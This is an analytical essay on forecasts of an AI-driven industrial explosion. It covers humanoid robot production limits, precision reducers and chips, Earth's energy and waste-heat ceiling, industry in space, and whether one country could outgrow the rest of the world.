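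Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments above 40,000. A growth rate calculated from one count for the first year and a different count for the second could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

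The market research firm IDC (2026) found that over 85% of humanoid robot deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Denain and Rivière therefore treat the six-month doubling time as an anomaly. Extending it would give about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031, far more than customers would buy for these uses. IDC forecasts just over 510,000 a year by 2030, which implies a doubling about every 14 months from Counterpoint's figure for 2026.

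### What a surge in demand could do

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand would no longer limit how fast factories expand. Denain and Rivière look at past emergencies to judge how much faster factories could then expand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the mobilization multiplied the yearly growth factor by 2.2. For Soviet tanks, the growth factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91, a multiple of 1.4.

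Denain and Rivière apply this range of 1.4 to 2.2 to robots. Production of wheeled robots now grows by a factor of 1.22 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives a factor of 1.7, which would shorten the doubling time from 42 months to 16. They estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot in general and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots.

Two of their six cases fall outside the range. American synthetic rubber went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, though the industry took four years to build. Annual growth in small camera-guided drones, which Ukraine and Russia use by the million, rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold worldwide, a multiple of 1.2. The drones are the only robots among the six cases, and with their multiple, wheeled robots would take 22 months to double. The range is only a rough guide because it comes from so few cases, most of them wartime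 weapons programmes, and the authors say they can't tell whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Output could not rise much above its trend until new factories were built. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking, and Denain and Rivière treat six to nine months as the fastest realistic time in China. Building a factory in Western countries usually takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

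The factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year would not be enormous. They would cover about 110 million square feet, equal to some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. This estimate assumes that a robot plant in Oregon will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year, though it now makes 500 at most. At that rate, its output per square foot would be close to a car factory's, so the assumption is a reasonable guess for a mature plant.

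### The gears in a robot's joints

Most of a humanoid robot's parts come from industries so large that demand from robot makers would barely affect them. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The exception is the precision reducer, a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, which allows a small motor to lift a heavy leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

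Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thigh. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six, so current production is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Each also needs four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and the 2 million made annually would supply the same number of robots. Production of strain wave gears, which fit into wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million.

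The true limit is lower, because industrial arms and other machines already use these parts. Robots with dexterous hands could also need three times as many of them. Still, 500,000 is ten times the number of humanoids Counterpoint expects for 2026. If shipments kept doubling every seven months, they would reach 500,000 in about two years.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and the factories need no clean rooms. Chinese firms are already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think existing plans would at least quadruple output by 2030, and that a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

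They combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027 and factories are under construction for much of 2028. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Wartime comparisons alone had given an estimate of 10 to 30 million, so accounting for actual parts and buildings cut it by about half or more.

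### How well the two studies agree

With emergency utilization and no construction lags, the number of robots in Binder's model passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. He assumes each robot replaces about four full-time workers, so 20 million could do the work of roughly half the American workforce.

He finds this broadly similar to Epoch AI's figures. A rough calculation supports him. If manufacturers make 200,000 humanoids a year when demand surges, reach 5 to 10 million a year three years later, and then double output annually, they would have built about 12 to 22 million by the end of the fourth year.

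But Binder's robots are all in the United States, while Denain and Rivière count robots made worldwide, nearly all of which now come from China. If America received a quarter of those robots, it would reach 20 million about two years later than in Binder's model. Robots that build robots, which Denain and Rivière leave out, could shorten that delay. Their study therefore supports an estimate of tens of millions of robots within several years of a breakthrough, but the support is stronger for the world than for one country.

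The difference may not matter much for total output, because robots are a small part of what the economy in Binder's model has to build, and power stations and raw materials limit its growth more. If he is right, a shortage of reducers would be a problem only in the first few years.

### The dispute over chips

One reader had suggested chips as the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips need little capital, but the reader was not convinced, doubting that even huge spending could expand the chip industry quickly. The reader thought chips might limit the fourth doubling, even if not the first. Another reader thought memory chips already gave a good idea of what such a shortage looks like.

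Binder's long-run rate describes an economy that has already built the right mix of plants, and he treated how fast today's economy could get there as a separate question. After modelling the changeover, he remained sceptical that there would be a chip shortage, but he allowed that one could be hidden inside a larger industry. This is a serious gap because the model has only 71 industries and groups chips with the rest of computers and electronics. It therefore counts a dollar of spare capacity for making circuit boards as capacity for making advanced processors.

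*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* concludes that even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip production would not grow much faster over the next decade. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tonnes. The essay also points out that engineers have to run real wafers and look for faults to raise a plant's yield, the share of chips that work. These bottlenecks are good reasons to expect a slow start, but they are weaker objections to Binder's scenario, in which AI also does the physical work of building the machines and plants.

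Full automation would also remove the constraint of skilled labour. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt's *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* finds that a shortage of trained people will probably limit how much AI computing power chipmakers can supply by 2034, though a large expansion is still plausible. AGI could relieve that shortage, but only if there are already enough chips to run it.

The number of chips needed depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight AI chips can control about 30 robots at once, so 20 million robots would need a little over 5 million chips. Chipmakers could supply those over four years without explosive growth in their own output. If human-level work needed 100 times as much computing, which is within the range of uncertainty Binder cites, the same robots would need more than 500 million chips, and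 chip supply would almost certainly limit growth until AI became more efficient.

According to another comment under the post, extreme-ultraviolet machines may be hard to multiply, but manufacturers could expand production of older kinds of chip much faster because those don't need them. Motor controllers and sensors can use older chips, while the AI that directs the robots competes for the newest ones. A shortage of the newest chips would therefore mainly limit the supply of AI workers, and would have much less effect on the supply of machines they operate.

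## Earth's energy ceiling and the resources of the solar system

However fast robot factories multiplied, they could not increase the sunlight that reaches Earth or stop waste heat from warming it. These two limits set the energy ceiling, the most power an economy on Earth could use. World energy use could grow about 500-fold before coming close to this ceiling, but that is only nine doublings. Growing from there to use the Sun's whole output would take another 35 doublings.

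Several writers on the strategic effects of AI have used such figures to argue that an industrial explosion would eventually move into space. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this argument in two long podcast interviews. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a shorter written version.

### The energy budget

People use an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts, counting every kind of fuel. The sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries about 10,000 times as much power.

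| Source of power | Watts | Doublings from today's use |
|---|---|---|
| Today's energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 0 |
| 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 10^16 | 9 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 44 |

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as Earth receives, a difference of 31 doublings. An economy using 5% of Earth's sunlight would need four doublings to use all of it and 35 to use the Sun's full output. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that Earth intercepts "around two-billionths" of that output, but the correct fraction is about one in two billion.

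The 5% comes from Davidson and Hadshar, who use it to estimate how many robots Earth could support. They expect energy to run short before raw materials. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 10^16 watts could power 10^14 equally efficient robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* repeats the figure and adds that it excludes expansion into space.

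The 100 watts runs a robot but doesn't cover the mines, smelters and factories that build and repair it. The world now uses about 2,500 watts per person for everything. If each robot needed that much, Earth could support about 4 trillion of them, which is still an enormous number but 25 times fewer than at 100 watts each.

Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to 10^14 takes 30 doublings, but energy would run short long before that. If robots and energy use both doubled every year, the economy would be using 10^16 watts after nine years, with about 50 million humanoids. After that, the number of robots could keep rising only if they took energy from other uses or became more efficient.

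Shulman divides the same budget among people. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he estimates that 5 or 10% of the sunlight would provide about a million watts per person. That could run 10,000 robots at 100 watts each, or computers doing the work of 50,000 human brains at 20 watts each. If the equivalent of each brain did work worth $100 an hour around the clock, the computers would produce about $44 billion of skilled work a year per person at today's wages, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion. So much labour would drive wages down, so the figure measures the amount of work and is a poor guide to future incomes. The estimate also depends on computers becoming as energy-efficient as brains.

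Collecting 5% of Earth's sunlight would require solar panels over much of the planet's surface. In sunny places, each square metre of ground receives roughly 200 watts, averaged over day and night. Panels that turned a quarter of this into electricity would have to cover 200 million square kilometres, more than all the land on Earth. Shulman has in mind panels with efficiencies of 40 or 50%. At 50%, they would still cover more than a quarter of the oceans. He points out that much of the sunlight over the oceans falls outside any country's territory.

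MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a smaller expansion. They write that solar power from less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could raise world energy use 100-fold. Their calculation assumes 500 watts per square metre, all of it usable. With 50% efficient panels and average sunlight, the share of the oceans needed would be closer to 6%.

They also calculate that panels on that scale would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times as much as geologists expect to find in deposits. They suggest extracting the rest from poorer rock or using other materials. Using other materials is more plausible, since Binder's figures imply that extracting copper from ordinary rock would take at least 100 times as much energy.

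### Waste heat and nuclear power

Nuclear plants could supply 10^16 watts without covering the oceans, but they would heat the planet. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, and Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero.

Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount. If power plants add F watts per square metre, the surface warms until the two balance again:

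new temperature = 288 × (1 + F/238)^(1/4)

Here 288 is today's average surface temperature in kelvins, about 15°C. Today's energy use adds 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the surface by about a hundredth of a degree. If all further growth in energy use came from nuclear power, the warming would reach 1.5°C after seven doublings, 3°C after eight, 6°C after nine and 11°C after ten.

Published estimates agree with this formula. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calculates warming of 7°C at 1.2 × 10^16 watts and 12°C at 2.2 × 10^16. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) describes 3°C as a possible tipping point that could bring widespread drought and famine. Both temperature calculations assume that Earth's reflectivity and greenhouse effect stay the same. But melting ice and extra water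 vapour would add to the warming, so the safe limit is probably lower.

Shulman says that with too many nuclear plants "eventually the oceans would boil". *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit" as the point where the surface temperature reaches 100°C. Under the formula, this happens between the thirteenth and fourteenth doublings, only four or five doublings after the 5% budget. Most of the planet would become unlivable long before then.

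Fusion would not help, because it also releases energy that Earth would not otherwise receive. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth. They estimate about 25°C of warming, though their formula gives about 37°C for half of all the sunlight that hits the planet. Both figures far exceed any forecast of warming from greenhouse gases.

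Solar panels on Earth add little net heat, since the light they collect would have warmed the ground or sea anyway. They add more where they are darker than the surface they cover, such as pale desert sand. Solar power beamed down from orbit would heat Earth as much as nuclear power does.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself. But 1,000 years of such growth is about 14 doublings, which would take today's energy use above the total sunlight Earth receives. Local solar panels could not supply that much, so the extra energy would have to come from fuel or from space.

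People could offset some waste heat by reflecting more sunlight. Canceling the warming from nine doublings of nuclear power would require reflecting about 8% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs, and ten doublings would require about 17%. Nuclear power could therefore ease a shortage of land for solar panels, but it would raise the energy ceiling by a few doublings at most.

### How soon growth would reach these limits

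None of these authors gives a timetable from today's energy use to the Sun's full output, but it follows from the number of doublings.

| Doubling time | Nine doublings, to 5% of Earth's sunlight | 35 more, to the Sun's whole output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 years | 35 years | 44 years |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 17.5 years | 22 years |
| 3 months | 2.3 years | 8.8 years | 11 years |
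| 1 month | 9 months | 2.9 years | 3.7 years |

At the world economy's current doubling time of 23 years, the first nine doublings would take about two centuries and all 44 about a thousand years.

The times in the table are measured from when the whole economy is already doubling at the stated speed. Binder's model of the changeover suggests electricity generation would take four to seven years to double the first time and another two or three to double again. If annual doubling began after that, the economy's energy use would reach 5% of Earth's sunlight 13 to 17 years after the start of the changeover.

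Annual doubling may be too fast. Fossil fuels could not support nine doublings, and Binder's figures for an economy without them imply a doubling time of about 20 months even if people consume nothing. At that rate, the first nine doublings would take 15 years and all 44 would take 73 years.

### What the authors say about leaving Earth

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, recorded in 2023, Shulman estimated that humanity uses less than a thousandth of Earth's "heat envelope", the energy use that the planet could sustain. He said industry could use the rest within a year if it reproduced as fast as fruit flies, which can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. He expected robots built with familiar technology to multiply more slowly, with a doubling time that starts below a year and falls to months.

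In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman mentions cyanobacteria, which can double in 12 hours, and duckweed, which takes a couple of days. He says a year of growth at such rates would use up the natural resources of Earth and the solar system. The arithmetic is correct, since 44 doublings at two days each take less than three months. But the claim depends on machines being able to travel to those resources and begin using them just as quickly.

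He estimates a doubling time of one month for energy. He starts from the time solar panels take to generate as much energy as was used to make them, which is about eight months for thin-film panels in the best deserts. He expects this time to fall roughly tenfold, partly because the price of panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1 now.

An energy payback time of eight months allows a doubling every five and a half months at best, so a tenfold improvement would leave some margin for building the panel factories. Past price declines are weak evidence that such an improvement is possible. Prices fell partly because manufacturers saved labour and built larger plants, so the energy needed to make a panel may not fall as far.

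Shulman then considers a country that sends self-copying machines into space a year or so before its rivals can. If the machines double 12 times in that year, there are 4,096 times as many, and he says they could already be on the Moon and "all the asteroids". Astronomers know of more than a million asteroids, so putting even one set of machines on each would require a first shipment of about 250 complete sets. The country also couldn't wait until it had used up Earth's energy, because the first nine doublings alone would take nine months at that speed.

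Shulman gives two reasons to move industry off Earth: to escape the heat limit and to spare nature. He suggests moving computing first, because it can send its results home as information. He considers it "quite likely" that self-copying industry would grow until natural resources stopped it. He also thinks it more likely than not that the broader transition to an AI-run economy, though not necessarily industry in space, would clearly begin within 20 years. In the second part of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he adds that the ever-faster doublings would soon end and that change would then become very slow.

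MacAskill and Moorhouse expect production in general to double "every few years or even months", based on construction times and the cost of robots. They cite fruit flies as evidence that it could eventually double in days or weeks. They give no separate doubling time for industry in space and don't say when industry would expand beyond Earth. They write that solar farms in space could capture "over a billion times as much energy again", assuming that the farms collect 0.1% of the Sun's output and a tenth of that becomes useful work. That would be about two billion times today's energy use, which would take 31 doublings to reach.

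They add that industry beyond Earth could become far larger than industry on it if growth continued, and that settlement of other stars could follow soon afterwards. They calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. The calculation shows that enough energy is available, but it doesn't cover how long people or machines would need to build the collectors and launchers.

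Davidson and Hadshar estimate growth only up to Earth's energy limit and do not model growth in space. Applying their one-year doubling time to the Moon or the asteroids therefore extends it beyond what they calculated.

### Factories without air, water or suppliers

Reaching the Sun's full output would take 44 doublings, 35 of them mostly in space. About four-fifths of the total time therefore depends on how long a doubling takes in space, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* criticises forecasts that make a similar leap by predicting a Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun) within a few years of automated AI research. Such forecasts cover how quickly AI could improve in much more detail than what building the swarm would require.

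The one-year estimates for Earth are based on American factories, which benefit from many things that don't appear in their accounts. Furnaces use free oxygen from the air. Rivers carry away heat and dissolve chemicals. If a bearing breaks, a supplier that makes thousands of them can deliver another the next day. An industry in space would have to make its own bearings, as well as air and water where it needed them. It would also be harder to get rid of heat in a vacuum and to travel between asteroids.

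All this would raise the amount of capital needed for each unit of output. If that amount tripled and nothing else changed, growth would be about a third as fast, so a one-year doubling time would become three years. The 35 doublings would then take 105 years instead of 35. The delay on Earth would be unchanged, so the total would rise from 44 years to 114.

Solar panels would collect more energy in space. Near Earth's orbit, a panel that always faces the Sun continuously receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, almost seven times the average in sunny places on the ground. Panels could therefore take much less time to generate the energy used to make them, provided that making them in space didn't take much more energy. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* treats energy payback as a limit on the growth of the whole economy, but it considers only energy systems that could plausibly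 be built on Earth, so it doesn't show how fast panels could multiply in space.

Earth could also send the parts that are hardest to make in space. This would help most at the beginning, when a few shipments could double the number of machines. After ten doublings, the industry would need about 1,000 times as many of those parts, and after 20, about a million times as many. To keep growing at that rate, it would have to make nearly everything itself.

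Shulman's biological examples show that complex organisms can copy themselves in days, but they live surrounded by water and nutrients. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms usually reproduce more slowly. Shulman replied that food is a large part of the reason, since farmed chickens with plenty of feed are far larger at six weeks than wild adults. That is a fair answer for Earth, but it implies that the supply of materials matters even more in space.

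Shulman's explanation of why the oceans are mostly empty supports the same point. Plants and other organisms that use sunlight capture only about 10^14 watts, roughly a two-thousandth of what reaches Earth, even though some can double in a day. In most of the ocean, nutrients sink out of reach, and life is abundant mainly where currents bring them back up. Shulman says people, unlike plankton, could build pumps. Machines in space could likewise build mines and transport, but they would have to copy this equipment too, and the plankton's doubling time doesn't include the time to build anything like it.

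### Would space matter only late?

A commenter called Tom, apparently Tom Davidson, doubted that space would affect who comes out ahead, even if growth is very fast. Responding to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he guessed that Earth has room for "so many orders of magnitude" of growth that one actor could gain a decisive advantage without leaving it, though he added that this might be wrong.

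Earth has room for the number of robots to grow by nine orders of magnitude, but for energy use to grow by fewer than three. Output could grow further than energy use if machines became more efficient, with a tenfold gain adding a little over three doublings. Faster growth would use up the room for energy sooner. If the doubling time started at a year and halved after every three doublings, as in Davidson and Hadshar's middle case, energy use would reach the 5% mark in a little over four years and would by then be doubling every six weeks.

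Four years could be long enough for one country to pull far ahead, so Tom may be right about the contest on Earth. The post's author replied that growth on Earth eventually reaches a limit, and that an actor who had already started an industrial explosion in space might benefit in the long run. Both could be right if space matters little in the first few years of growth and much more later.

Another comment on the post claims that the first actor to start a Dyson swarm would probably gain a decisive advantage, and that this is "probably only 10-35 years away". To use the Sun's whole output by then, an economy would have to double every three to nine months from now on. Launching the first collectors would take far less growth, so the forecast is more plausible for starting a swarm than for finishing one.

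Growth might also stop because nobody wants that much energy. An article on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, raises the possibility that modest numbers of solar panels could meet all of humanity's needs and make Dyson spheres unnecessary. This is plausible for household consumption but less convincing for computing or for countries trying to outgrow one another, where rivalry would drive demand.

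Shulman expects that a rich society could choose to leave Earth's oceans and deserts alone. That choice would make space matter sooner. If people allowed industry to use only 0.5% of Earth's sunlight instead of 5%, the limit would be 50 times today's energy use, between five and six doublings away. At one doubling a year, industry would reach that limit about three years before it would have reached the 5% limit.

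## Davidson and Parrack on space resources and national advantage

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He suggests this could happen if growth favours the largest economy, or if the leader takes resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Davidson calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, has since looked more closely at what a lead in space would be worth.

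### Why a lead might widen

When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. American output is about eight times British output, and would stay so. Davidson expects AGI to end this pattern, because an economy that can turn output into more labour may grow faster as it gets larger. He illustrates the idea with

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start and k is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with $20 trillion of output and grows at 5% a year, while another starts with $10 trillion and grows at 2.5%.

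| Years | Larger economy ($ trillion) | Smaller economy ($ trillion) | Larger country's share | Its growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40 | 13 | 75% | 0.1 |
| 15 | 80 | 16 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 17.5 | 160 | 18 | 90% | 0.4 |
| 19 | 400 | 19 | 95% | 1 |
| 19.8 | 2,000 | 20 | 99% | 5 |

By the time the larger country has 90% of the total, its output would be growing fast enough to double in 21 months. This fits Davidson's remark that one country could dominate only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. A 99% share requires growth fast enough to double output in about seven weeks.

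The smaller country follows the same path 20 years behind. The delay stays constant, but output doubles more and more times in 20 years, so the gap in output widens. If growth stopped at some limit, the smaller country would reach it 20 years after the larger one.

Davidson's equation is based on the assumption that larger economies grow faster. In Binder's model, growth depends on production methods and how much people reinvest, not on the size of the economy. Size could still matter through the experience curve, since Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number. Davidson's equation matches the fastest case, in which the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots doubles.

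### More than half of world output

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow the US economy. A country or trading bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he writes that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. But Britain's share must have started below an eighth, so its rise is weak evidence about a country that already has a quarter. China could also produce more than half if it led in AI, and the United States and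 its allies together already do.

A bare majority would not be enough in practice. In Davidson's equation, 1/Y falls by the same amount each year in every country, which gives

final ratio = 1 + M(r − 1)

where r is the leader's output divided by everyone else's at the start, and M is how many times over the leader has grown. If the growth rate doubles only after every three doublings of output, the middle case for robots, the same formula applies to the cube roots of the three quantities. The table gives M, the growth the leader needs.

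| Leader's share at the start | To reach 90%, Davidson's equation | To reach 99%, Davidson's equation | To reach 90%, slower learning | To reach 99%, slower learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 200-fold | 2,400-fold | 520,000-fold | 20 million-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 200-fold | 420-fold | 16,000-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold | 74-fold | 36-fold | 1,400-fold |

Energy use on Earth can grow only about 500-fold. Davidson has suggested that growth on Earth could settle the contest before space matters, and the table supports this if the leader starts with around 70%. With 51%, the leader would probably reach that limit first. The United States also covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so it would have to collect sunlight over the high seas to use most of the planet's energy budget.

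### The cost of cutting off trade

One objection is that no country makes everything a growing economy needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about printing chips. Davidson is not convinced, because a fast-growing economy would soon recover. He supposes that a sudden break in trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

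How soon an economy regains its former output depends on how fast it was growing before the break. In Davidson's equation, a smaller economy also grows more slowly. An economy that had been doubling every week would recover in about three weeks, but one that had been doubling every year would need nearly three years. The losses might also be unequal. If American output fell to a third of its former level and everyone else's fell to half, an American share of 60% of the total would shrink to 50%.

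### Copying

Davidson considers technology copying a much stronger objection. The leader has to discover new methods, while others can imitate them, and this imitation helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Foreign companies can also train their own AI on the output of any model they can rent, and can take apart any robot they can buy to copy its design.

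This objection undermines the equation. If large economies grow faster because they learn more, their advantage lasts only while other countries lack that knowledge. Once all countries share it, their costs fall together and their shares of world output stop changing.

Davidson also expects much of the new industry to grow outside the leading country. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are elsewhere. An American AI might direct German workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

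To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make, which would reduce American output. Davidson doubts that it would do this by default. He thinks it more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He remains unsure whether copying would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

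Past catch-up growth between rich and poor countries may be a poor guide here. In a March 2026 interview with Forethought, Trammell discussed why it could end. One possible reason is that companies would no longer build factories abroad to employ low-wage workers. Parrack has argued in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, that America's lead in AI research is illusory if China can steal or imitate its models overnight. He considers America's roughly ninefold advantage in AI computing power more important than a research lead of a few months.

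A last objection is that if 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Knowing this might stop the 51 from starting. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

### Would a six-month lead be enough?

One reader of the essay thought Davidson had overestimated how easily countries could copy each other's technology. If AI made one country's research 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because no human employee would know the secrets. The reader thought even Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead in a very rapid AI take-off, provided nobody attacked or blockaded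 it.

Davidson replied that foreign firms would have AI too, either slightly older or rented from competing American companies, and that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. He granted that in such a take-off, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster, and that German firms using Chinese AI might then be unable to keep up. But he expected AI progress to slow eventually. Other countries would then catch up in AI while industry might still have years of growth ahead.

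Davidson and the reader also disagreed about companies with essential knowledge. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the leader's competitor. The reader thought the leading AI company could buy ASML, steal its data or go to its suppliers. Davidson answered that ASML keeps its secrets offline and in people's heads, and that starting again with its suppliers would take many months.

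Much of this dispute depends on the doubling time. Suppose two countries have equal industries, and one starts growing six months before the other. If industry doubles every year, the first country's industry ends up 41% larger. If it doubles every four months, the first country's industry is 2.8 times as large, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as large. The reader's conclusion therefore requires a doubling time of about a month, far shorter than the four to eight months Binder estimates for existing technology. Davidson thought it hard to know whether industry could double in under three months so soon after a burst of AI progress.

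In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. He imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the about $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Davidson would bet against this immediately after AGI, although he later added that a further burst of AI progress would make it more plausible. At Binder's speeds, the company would need three to six years to overtake everyone else, even if their capital did not grow.

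### Taking resources that nobody owns

Space could allow a country to keep a lead that it would otherwise lose. Suppose the United States has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. When it reaches the limits of technology, it will stop growing and other countries will catch up. But nearly all the Sun's energy misses Earth, so if the United States has by then taken 90% of the solar system's resources, the others can catch up only in technology. Their solar collectors would be just as good, but they would have room for only a ninth as many. The United States would keep its lead permanently, even though its share of space resources was no larger than its share of world output.

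A country with 60% of world output that takes 60% of the resources in space still has 60% at the end. To enlarge its lead, it would have to take a larger share, say more than 90%. Davidson leaves open whether it could. Other countries would know what was at stake and might insist on their share, but the leader might convince them that it would respect their sovereignty, and arriving first might bring advantages that size alone does not.

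The argument about permanence is the stronger of the two, but it holds only if the lead lasts. In the first table, the smaller country is 20 years behind. At one doubling a year, growing from Earth's energy limit to the Sun's full output takes 35 years, so the follower would arrive while many doublings remained. The leader would have to hold on to resources for years before it could use them. MacAskill still considers the risk serious enough to need new rules for deep space. In *How to make the future better*, he warns that acquiring the solar system's resources could give one country or company more power than the rest of the world combined.

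### Who can reach space

In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (November 2026), Parrack and Davidson discussed why the American company SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its giant rocket, Starship, is flying.

The present share is much lower when measured in launches. SpaceX made 170 orbital launch attempts in 2025, about 52% of the world total, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes more than five in six American launches to SpaceX in *Key Takeaways from “Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market”*. If that proportion held in 2025, the United States made at most 62% of the world's launches, and other countries made about 125 or more. The United States also leads in total mass put into orbit, which matters more for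 building an industry there.

As a rough calculation, suppose other countries' 125 launches a year carry eight tonnes each, or 1,000 tonnes in total. To reach 99%, the United States would have to launch 99,000 tonnes a year, or almost three Starship flights a day at 100 tonnes each. One flight a day would give it about 97%, and one a week 84%. If other countries launched ten times as much, three flights a day would give it 92%. A very large American share is therefore plausible even if Starship falls well short of its targets, but 99% requires both a very high flight rate and little growth in the tonnage other countries launch.

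Starship's future flight rate is disputed. Kasaboski (2026), in *SpaceX’s Starship*, expects the rocket to affect launch frequency and prices less than the satellite industry anticipates. A reader of *Will we put data centers in space?*, Forethought's earlier interview with Parrack, objected that even the interview's slow scenario has three flights a day in 2031. The reader saw less than a 5% chance of daily flights by 2032, and likewise of launch costs falling to $100 a kilogram.

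### What arriving first is worth

McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas warn in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners often assume moving first brings an advantage without defining what a first mover is. Parrack and Davidson discuss more specific advantages, including scarce orbits, more chances to iterate, space robotics and mass that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

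A country seems to gain little by taking the best orbits and lunar sites first. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that if one country filled the best orbits with data centres or claimed the best sites on the Moon, a rival's costs would rise by $49 billion to $73 billion, or 5 to 7% of a $1 trillion project. For an industry that doubles every year, starting 5 to 7% smaller means a delay of four or five weeks. Mackey, in *Regulation Without Appropriation*, writes that the first to reach the Moon could lock everyone else out forever. That could be true of a particular crater, but other sites, orbits and asteroids would remain.

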